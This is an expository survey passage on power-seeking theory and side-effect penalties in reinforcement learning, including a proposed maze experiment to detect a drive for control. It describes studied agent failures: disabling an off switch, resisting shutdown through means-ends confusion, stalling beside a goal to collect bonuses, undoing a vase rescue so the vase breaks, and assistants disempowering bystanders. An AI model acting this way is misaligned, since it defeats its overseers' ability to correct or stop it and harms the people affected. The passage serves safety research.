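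Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about a particular agent from facts about reassigned rewards, because the agent maximizes the values it has, not a shuffled version of them. A person who would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her didn't come close to preferring robbery, however many harmful alternatives one can list. He also thinks a capable learner with reasonably good training is unlikely to end up with shuffled values. This is a fair objection to the random draw, but his evidence about real systems is weaker. He notes that a language model, when asked whether it would collect keys and ignore the chests, explained why this would be a mistake. But Ngo and colleagues point out that understanding what people want differs from being motivated to do it, and a model's answer is mostly evidence of understanding.

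Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly responds to an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. He finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, and tries to say how much. He defines an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about, and considers agents with random preferences that favor no outcome in advance. If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The agent may also accept some risk to reach that position.

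Most real choices close some options and open others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. His counterexample has four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that likes all but one outcome is sure to get one it likes in the first position, but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/3 chance in the first and a 1/2 chance in the second. So which position is more powerful depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes.

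An agent whose goal is a single state is about as hard to satisfy as possible, since it values one outcome and is indifferent among the rest. Its designers usually know how often it will receive each goal, so they can rank every position by its average value across goals. Tarsney's result rules out such a ranking only for someone who knows almost nothing about the agent's preferences. He expects his positive results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. He doesn't claim that real agents' goals are random.

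### When the goal is an input

The theorems' premises fit goal-conditioned agents unevenly:

| Premise | Does it hold when the goal is an input? |
|---|---|
| The agent has one fixed goal, which observers don't know | No. The command supplies the goal and can change it. |
| Each possible goal counts equally | Only if the trainers issue commands that evenly. |
| The agent acts optimally | Roughly, for goals it has practiced well. |
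| The agent can collect the same reward repeatedly | Not under the 2015 definition, which pays once. Contrastive values do count time spent at the goal. |
| The agent can't return to any training state | Rarely, since most agents work where they trained. |

The first row makes the biggest difference. Turner and colleagues' result is about what most goals would lead an agent to do, and a goal-conditioned agent can receive all those goals in turn. From S it will go to the hub under three of the four commands, much as the theorem suggests, and into D under the fourth. The fact that most commands lead to the hub doesn't give the agent any reason to resist the command it has.

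Krakovna and Kramar's idea of a training-compatible set is more useful here if the set covers rewards for pairs of states and goals. Training fixes what the agent should do for the pairs it has practiced. A hidden preference for control is compatible with that training if it never changes the best action for those pairs, or changes it too rarely to matter. The preference could therefore show up in new states, under unfamiliar or blank goals, when two routes are equally good, or when the agent is commanded to enter dead ends it has rarely practiced entering. Relabeling shrinks the training-compatible set by adding practiced pairs, including pairs for goals nobody commanded.

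### A controlled test

A direct experiment would give a fully trained goal-conditioned network no goal, a random goal or a dead-end goal, and compare it with agents that are known to have a preference for control or to lack one. Whether anyone has already run such an experiment is unchecked. It wouldn't need much computing power, and could go as follows:

1. Generate several hundred small mazes, each with one hub, several rooms and two dead ends. Make every action reliable, so that the hub isn't also the safer choice. Vary the hub's position and appearance, so that a liking for the center or for a certain color can't pass for a preference for control. Keep half of the mazes for testing.
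2. Train agents that differ in one respect only, with at least ten training runs for each type.
3. Check that each agent can reach the goals used in the tests. An agent with a strong drive might fail this check for dead ends because it refuses to enter them. To separate refusal from inability, put it where every available move leads into one dead end or the other and see whether it picks the one it was told to enter.
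4. Test each agent with a blank goal, with random goal embeddings of a realistic size, with a command to enter a nearby dead end, and with a goal it can reach by two equally short routes, one of which passes through the hub.

If ordinary goal-conditioned training creates no drive, the results should look roughly like this:

| Training | Blank goal | Random goals | Dead end commanded | Equal routes |
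|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal per episode, with relabeling | No consistent destination | Destination varies with the embedding | Enters at once | No preference |
| One move before the goal arrives | Goes to the hub | Destination varies | Enters at once | No preference |
| Goal hidden in some samples | Goes to the hub | Uncertain | Enters at once | No preference |
| New goal every five steps, all counted, γ = 0.99 | Uncertain | Uncertain | Refuses | No preference |
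| Permanent control bonus | Goes to the hub | Mostly the hub | Refuses if the bonus is large enough | Takes the hub route |

Researchers could train one more agent to test whether useful habits persist. They would almost never command it to enter a dead end during training, and they would exclude dead ends from relabeling. If it later stayed out of dead ends when commanded to enter them, while an otherwise identical agent trained with ordinary relabeling went in, this would support the conjecture about habits and show that relabeling protects against them. To see whether the habit had become a preference for the hub itself, the researchers could then open new passages between the rooms, so that the hub no longer had any advantage, and check whether the agent still went there.

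The agent with the control bonus shows whether the test can detect a drive. A planner that acts on exact values and breaks ties at random shows how often an agent with no drive passes through the hub.

The equal-routes test is the most sensitive, but it can miss a weak drive. Suppose the agent acts on V(s, g) + λV̄(s), where V̄ is the average goal value, and the first steps of the two routes differ in V̄ by 0.0475, the gap between H and S. If the network's values are typically off by 0.01, the effect of any λ below about 0.2 will be too small to distinguish from these errors in a single choice. However, errors should favor the hub in some networks and the other route in others, while a real drive would favor the hub in nearly all of them. The researchers would therefore need to average over many mazes and training runs to rule out a weak drive.

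## Reusing goal-reaching values in later tasks

An agent that has no preference for control after goal-conditioned training can still acquire one later if its designers reuse the learned values. They might use the values as initial estimates for another task, as a controller that a higher-level policy directs, or as part of a reward. Using them in a reward is the riskiest because it changes which behavior is best.

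### Values as a starting point

The simplest way to reuse learned values is to start a new task with them instead of random ones. Schaul and colleagues tested this in a three-room Lava World. They trained a universal value function with 15-dimensional embeddings on one set of goals, then continued training it on new goals. It did well on the new goals after about 1,000 samples, compared with about 100,000 when the same network was trained from scratch.

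That hundredfold saving doesn't count the original training. The test was also one of the paper's supervised experiments, in which the researchers gave the network correct values to copy, so it measures how quickly a network can fit the values for new goals. An agent would also have to discover those values by acting. The rooms, the lava and the effects of each action stayed the same too.

Knowledge of the layout carries over to later tasks. Schaul and colleagues suggest that other learners could use the state embeddings to represent states, and show that the embeddings for a one-room Lava World reproduced its loop and its dead ends. A new learner could use that information to stay out of dead ends or to find them, depending on what its task rewards.

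Starting values can still bias an agent for a while. In the five-state example, suppose a new task rewards only entering the dead end, D, and the agent starts with the average goal values as its estimates. It first heads for the hub, H, whose average is 0.9025, and ignores D, whose average is 0.25. But every unrewarded step at H lowers its estimate, and tabular Q-learning with enough exploration eventually corrects the other estimates. The bias could last if the designers froze the network or stopped training early.

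### Values as a controller

A universal value function can also supply skills for later tasks. An option is a policy with a rule for when to stop. Schaul and colleagues propose a universal option, which takes any goal g, uses the values for g to choose actions, and stops when it reaches g. A higher-level policy, or manager, can then choose "go to g" as if it were a single action.

The manager can also use these values to estimate how much a subgoal is worth. If V(s, g) is the discounted probability of reaching g, and W(g) is the value of the new task from g onward, then choosing g is worth about V(s, g) × W(g). This is correct only if nothing along the way affects the task's reward. The controller can't account for such effects either, because it receives the subgoal but not the task's reward.

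*Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows how much this can matter, using an example with two rooms joined by a hallway. The start is in one room and the goal is in the other. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. A field lies between the start and the hallway, and each step in it gives a reward of −1, so a single step there cancels the reward for reaching the goal. The best route goes around the field and has a value of about 0.84.

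The hallway is an obvious subgoal, since every route passes through it, but a controller trained only to get there quickly walks straight across the field. The researchers gave a planner accurate models of the four basic moves and of this controller as an additional option. The planner eventually found the best route, but more slowly than with the basic moves alone. They suggest this was because the option added computation at every state and was rarely part of a good route.

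Their remedy is to train the option on the task's own rewards, plus a bonus for stopping in a state with a chosen feature, such as being in the hallway. This option goes around the field, and planning with it was much faster than with either alternative. However, it is less general, because it reflects one task's rewards and may be wrong for the next task.

*Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models* (2022) describes a compromise, in which the controller's reward on each step is

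cR + (1 − c)(−1)

Here R is the task's reward and c is between 0 and 1. With c = 0 the controller learns to reach the subgoal as quickly as possible, and with c = 1 it maximizes only the task's reward. But if the task gives a reward of 0.1 on every step and c is above about 0.91, the controller receives a positive reward on each step, so it does best by never reaching the subgoal.

A manager can sometimes avoid penalties by choosing subgoals closer together, such as a series of points around the field. This makes the controller less likely to go wrong, but the manager then has to make more decisions, which the options were supposed to prevent. Arora instead learns universal values at both levels, one set for choosing among skills and another for choosing actions within a skill. On familiar goals, this version reached its targets about as quickly as an agent with exact values, while an ordinary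 universal value function did much worse. Arora attributes the difference to forcing many skills into one compact representation.

Hierarchies also make it harder to tell where a preference comes from. A manager may often send its controller to the hub because the hub is on the way to many places, or because the manager receives a bonus for control. The controller would behave the same way in both cases. To find out whether the controller has a drive of its own, a researcher would have to remove the manager and command the controller directly.

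### New rewards for old policies

Successor features let an agent account for costs along the way without learning a new controller. The method assumes that any task's reward is a weighted sum of events the agent can recognize, such as picking up an object or bumping into a wall:

reward = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … = w · e

The list e records which events happened on a step, and the weights w define the task. For each policy it knows, the agent learns N(s, a), the discounted number of times it should expect each event after taking action a in state s and then following that policy. These expected counts are the successor features. They obey a Bellman equation in which the events replace the reward, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can learn them. The policy's value on any new task is then simply

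Q(s, a) = w · N(s, a)

Suppose the agent in the five-state example is in S and has two old policies, one for going to room A and one for going to D. The events are entering H, entering A and entering D, and γ = 0.9.

| Old policy, starting from S | Enters H | Enters A | Enters D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Go to D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A new task gives a reward of 2 for entering A and 1 for entering D, with a penalty of 0.5 for entering the hub. Going to A is worth 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3 and going to D is worth 1, so the agent goes to A. If the penalty rises to 1, going to A is worth 0.8, so the agent goes to D instead. It makes both decisions without more training. It could not make them from V(s, A) alone, because V(s, A) doesn't show whether the agent passes through the hub.

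At each state, the agent can take the action with the highest value under any of its old policies, a method called generalized policy improvement. If the successor features are accurate, the resulting behavior is at least as good as the best old policy and may be better.

*Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) combines successor features with universal value functions. Its network takes a description z of the task a policy was meant to solve and outputs that policy's successor features. The agent multiplies these by the weights w of the new task. If z equals w, the result is an ordinary universal value function. If z ranges over the training tasks, the result is generalized policy improvement. The agent can also use both w and the training tasks as values of z.

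Borsa and colleagues bound how far the agent can fall short of the best possible behavior. One part of the bound grows with the distance between the new task and the nearest one the agent draws on, and another grows with the errors in the successor features. The first part includes a factor of 2/(1 − γ), which is 20 when γ = 0.9 and 200 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak for agents that look far ahead. It also doesn't cover events missing from the list. If breaking a vase isn't on the list, no choice of weights can make the agent avoid it.

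This design makes one kind of unconditional drive difficult. If every weight is zero, every action has a value of exactly zero, however badly the network has generalized. For any one old policy, an error that favors the hub under the weights w disfavors it when the signs of the weights are reversed. The agent could still inherit a habit of going there if every old policy passes through the hub, because it may then fail to find a route that avoids the hub.

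### Values as rewards

The most direct way to turn goal-reaching values into a drive is to add them to the agent's reward. Suppose an agent starts at H and has a new task that gives a reward of 1 the first time it enters D. Its designers want it to keep its options open where possible, so on every step they add a bonus of β times the average goal value of the state it enters or stays in.

With γ = 0.9, staying at the hub forever earns

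0.9025β × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9.025β

Going to D takes the agent through S, whose average is 0.855, and then leaves it in D, where it collects 0.25β per step for good. The total is

0.855β + 0.9(1 + 0.25β) + 0.81(0.25β) + … = 0.9 + 3.105β

Staying is better when 5.92β exceeds 0.9, so the agent never does its task if β is above about 0.15. With γ = 0.99 and the averages recalculated, this limit falls to about 0.014, for the same reason as with the empowerment bonus.

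V(s, D) still correctly identifies the shortest route to D, and the agent could follow it. This value only describes what the agent could do, but the bonus rewards the agent for being able to do it.

Krakovna and colleagues guard against this in their future-task reward, which adds average goal value to the task's reward. Until the current task ends, they multiply this bonus by 1 − γ, the probability that the task ends on that step. In the five-state example, this raises the limit on β tenfold, to about 1.5. The agent still does not finish its task when β is above the limit, so Krakovna and colleagues search for the largest β that lets it finish.

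Using the value for a single goal as a reward can fail in the same way, even when it is the right goal. Suppose the agent is in S, and its task pays 1 for entering D and then ends. If the bonus is βV(s, D), entering D earns 1 + β. Staying in S forever earns 0.9β on every step, for a discounted total of 9β. If β is above 0.125, the agent does best by staying in S, next to its goal, and never entering D.

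### Why potential-based shaping is safe

The shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) makes it possible to use the same values as feedback without changing which behavior is best. The score Φ is called a potential, and over a long run the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) + γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. If the potentials are bounded, the second term shrinks to zero as T grows. So every policy starting from s₀ gets the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀), and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

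In the five-state example, let Φ be β times the average goal value. An agent that stays at H now receives −0.09025β per step, for a discounted total of −0.9025β. An agent that goes to D receives −0.133β for moving to S, −0.63β for entering D and −0.025β for each step it spends there. Its discounted total is also −0.9025β. Entering D is therefore better by 0.9, the value of the task itself, however large β is.

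If the task stops after T steps, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) no longer shrinks to zero, so the agent has an incentive to finish in a state with a high potential. Setting the potential of every final state to zero removes this incentive.

The guarantee covers the best policy but not the speed of learning. With average goal value as the potential, an agent receives a penalty of 0.63β when it first enters D, which could discourage it if it hasn't yet learned how the bonuses cancel. The value for the right goal, Φ(s) = V(s, D), is a better potential. Each step along the shortest route from H to D then has a bonus of zero, while waiting or turning back brings an immediate penalty, so the agent can tell good steps from bad ones long before it reaches the goal.

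The same guarantee makes shaping useless for preventing side effects. If breaking a vase is part of the best policy for a badly specified reward, it is still part of the best policy after shaping. Protecting the vase requires changing which policy is best, which carries the risk that shaping avoids.

### Means mistaken for ends

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the general form of the mistake in reward learning, where a program infers a reward function from a person's choices. The values in their setting therefore come from people, not from a universal value function. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may only want to be healthy. A program that can't distinguish these motives may reward eating vegetables as an end when the person values it only as a means to health.

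The example has three states: a common state, a means and an end. The common state gives a reward of 0, and an attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. Success takes the agent to the means, where the reward is −1 per step. From there, the agent can stay or move on to the end, which gives a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step, which the agent gets by always moving on from the means to the end.

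Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average reward of about 0.97 per step. If the program wrongly assigns a reward of 5 to the means, staying there forever appears to earn an average of 5 per step, while moving on appears to earn about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average reward is −1, the worst any policy can achieve.

To express how confused a reward is, Marklund and colleagues mix the true reward r with the value V* that each state has under the best policy:

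(1 − k) r(s) + k V*(s)

They prove that for any fixed amount of confusion k above zero, the agent gets the worst possible average reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a k of just over 2% is enough.

Marklund and colleagues also show how a program could learn to make this mistake. In a common training method, a person chooses between two short clips of behavior, and the program is trained as if people prefer the clip with more reward in it. But people also consider where a clip ends, and may prefer one in which the agent has earned nothing yet but is about to succeed. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with enough data the program learns V* as the reward, up to a constant. With longer clips, it learns some mixture of V* and the actual reward.

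An environment is vulnerable when states with high rewards are hard to revisit and the agent can spend a lot of time in states with high values but low rewards. The five-state example with a bonus has the same structure, since D gives its reward only once and the agent can stay at the hub forever. But the agent overvalues different things in the two cases, because Marklund and colleagues mix in the value for one true purpose, while average goal value covers many purposes, including ones nobody has.

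Their theorem applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general version to future work. They cite a 2018 study of agents that learned Atari games from human feedback as evidence from a more complex environment. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung, apparently because it received a high learned reward when it was about to succeed.

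The paper also describes how such confusion could lead an agent to avoid shutdown. If a person's goal is for the agent to shut down, steps toward shutdown have high value. An agent rewarded for those steps may stay on to keep taking them. It would be treating staying on as an end in itself, whereas the agents in the power-seeking theorems avoid shutdown as a means to other ends.

Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by subtracting the value of the state the agent leaves. Marklund and colleagues credit the method to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell. They also cite a related result by Knox and colleagues, that using Q*(s, a) − V*(s) as the reward leaves the best policies unchanged. This difference measures how much worse an action is than the best one. But agents did poorly in several environments when the learned reward only approximated it.

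### Penalties for lost options

Researchers who want to prevent side effects do mean to change the best policy. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the task's reward:

reward − β × (distance from a baseline)

The baseline is a state for comparison, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the distance with goal-reaching values. For every state, they ask how much harder it is to reach from the agent's actual state than from the baseline, and they average the losses:

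(1/n) Σ max( V(baseline, g) − V(s, g), 0 )

where the sum runs over all n states as goals. This comparison differs from a bonus for average goal value in an important way. Suppose the agent in the five-state example is in S and the baseline is to stay there. The table gives the average loss and also the average change, which counts gains as well as losses.

| Agent's move from S | Average loss | Average change |
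|---|---|---|
| Stay in S | 0 | 0 |
| Go to H | 0.038 | 0.094 |
| Enter D | 0.704 | 0.724 |

Both penalties strongly discourage the agent from entering the dead end, but neither encourages it to move to the hub. The agent receives no penalty for staying where it is, so it has no reason to seek extra control.

Comparing values goal by goal also reveals damage that an average can hide. If an agent destroys one option and creates another, its average goal value or empowerment may not change. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent at a sushi restaurant that replaces a dish on the conveyor belt with a vase, which then breaks. Empowerment could stay the same, so a penalty for losing empowerment would not count the broken vase, but a penalty that measures the loss for each goal and then averages those losses would.

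A simpler penalty, for being unable to return to the baseline, fails differently. It reaches its maximum after one irreversible action, so further damage doesn't increase it. In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way. Pushing it in either direction made the starting state unreachable, but one direction also wedged the box permanently in a corner. Agents with the simple penalty took the shorter route and wedged the box, while agents with the goal-by-goal penalty pushed it the other way.

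Choosing the baseline is harder, because an agent that compares its situation with the starting state has an incentive to prevent changes it didn't cause. In the sushi environment, a person eats the dish when it reaches the end of the belt, which makes every state with the dish intact unreachable. Agents with the goal-by-goal penalty and the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt.

Comparing the outcome with a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the start solves the sushi problem but can create another. In a second environment, the agent had to rescue a vase that would otherwise break at the end of a belt, so the rescued vase counted as a departure from the baseline. Some agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to break. The 2018 paper therefore favors a stepwise baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing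 at that moment. This comparison also has to simulate what happens next. Otherwise, the agent could drop a vase from a tall building without a penalty because the vase hasn't landed yet.

In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues return to the baseline that runs from the start. In their example, an agent opens a door to leave a house and lets in wind that will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gains nothing by closing it. The baseline from the start rewards it for closing the door. Both papers have a good case, because the penalty treats undoing one's own damage the same as undoing the task. Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back both return the world to what it would have been if the agent had done nothing.

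The 2020 paper also tests whether a learned universal value function is good enough for this purpose. In a deterministic environment, the method replaces V(s, g) with the smaller of V(s, g) and V(baseline, g) before averaging, so the agent earns nothing for making a goal easier to reach than it would have been by default. The experiments used a small two-stream network with five numbers per embedding and sampled ten goals per update. In the two puzzles, the agent must collect coins without trapping boxes against the walls. The table shows the average number of incidents per episode at the end of training.

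| Addition to the task's reward | Takes the sushi | Breaks the vase | Wedges the box | Boxes trapped, two-box puzzle | Boxes trapped, three-box puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, learned values, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, learned values, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

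With exact values and a baseline, the agent caused no incidents in the first four environments, but the exact method ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. With learned values, the agent could handle the larger puzzle and avoided most of the damage, but it still trapped one box per episode, so it was not safe. The first column is the most relevant to the question of a drive. It shows that without a baseline, agents rewarded for keeping future tasks possible took a person's food in about two-thirds of episodes, compared with almost none when a baseline was used. Krakovna and colleagues prove that the baseline removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments.

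Attainable utility preservation extends the idea from single-state goals to arbitrary rewards. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019). The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, and the agent learns a value Qᵢ for each. The penalty for an action a is

Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing) |

usually divided by a scale, such as the size of the values if the agent does nothing. If each auxiliary reward pays for reaching one state, once, this is close to the average change in the five-state table. The auxiliary rewards needn't have anything to do with what people want. Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents with randomly drawn auxiliary rewards still did their tasks, kept other states reachable and avoided side effects in simple environments.

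The absolute value penalizes the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. The 2018 paper on relative reachability includes a test in which the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal. With a baseline of doing nothing from the start, agents penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalized for any change left it alone. The episode ends in that baseline, so an agent that stays on gains options, which a penalty for losses doesn't count. The result depends on how the environment represents shutdown, and the researchers note that it doesn't hold in another environment where an interrupted agent merely gets stuck.

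Penalizing gains may also make the agent avoid useful changes. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility preservation, defends using the absolute value as a way to avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. A designer who cares more about usefulness might prefer to penalize only losses and protect the off switch by other means.

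All these penalties need a sensible default action. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so a penalty measured against that default wouldn't count spilling coffee in the car as a side effect. The 2018 experiments also used small grid worlds and a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened by default. A robot in a kitchen wouldn't have such a simulator.

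### Assistants that give people more options

The penalties described so far protect the agent's own abilities. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes the future-task reward as a reward for the agent's own ability to complete possible tasks. An agent that locks a room and keeps the key can still reach everything inside, but nobody else can. Another line of work therefore rewards an assistant for what a person can do.

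*AvE* (2020), short for "assistance via empowerment", adds a measure of a person's empowerment to an assistant's reward. The assistant doesn't need to know what the person wants. It removes obstacles so that the person can reach a goal alone, rather than taking them there. The paper describes this as the first successful use of the idea with real users. An assistant that already knew the person's goal performed better, so the method is most useful when the goal is hard to infer.

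*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to writing code. The assistant learns to write the longest stretch of text whose total probability under a language model stays above a threshold. If the threshold were 50% and each word were 99% predictable, it would write 68 words before stopping. It would stop almost at once at a design decision with several plausible continuations. Predictable text gives the person little influence over the result, so the assistant can write it without taking a choice away from them.

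However, people don't always want more options. Suppose a person in the five-state example is in S and intends to enter D, perhaps to settle there for good. If the assistant does nothing, the person has 1.58 bits of empowerment now and none afterward. If the assistant locks the door to D, the person keeps at least 1 bit on every step, for a discounted total of at least 10 when γ = 0.9. An assistant that maximizes the person's empowerment over time therefore locks the door. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) says that perhaps the main risk of the approach is that it may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits their ability to pursue others.

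That paper also warns that someone has to decide whose empowerment counts, and that reversing the sign of the reward would produce an assistant that takes control away. Even with the right sign, helping one person can harm another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulate an assistant that moves boxes around a grid shared by a user and a bystander, both of whom walk to a series of goals. The assistant earns reward only for the user's empowerment. The researchers compare the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under a reference assistant, for example one that acts at random:

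harm to bystander = empowerment with reference assistant − empowerment with trained assistant

Both terms are discounted totals over an episode. The harm was positive, meaning the bystander lost at least a little influence, in 27% to 96% of randomly generated layouts, depending on the kind of assistant and the rules of the environment. The simulated bystander followed a fixed policy, while a real person might move out of the way or complain.

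Yang and colleagues argue that reachability penalties could miss this harm. A state may remain reachable in principle even when the assistant, not the bystander, determines whether the bystander gets there. Their theorem describes when the harm occurs. The trained assistant must choose actions that help the user at the bystander's expense more often than the reference assistant does, and the bystander must lose more from these actions than it gains elsewhere. Changing the assistant's objective greatly changed how often this happened, even in identical layouts. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm.
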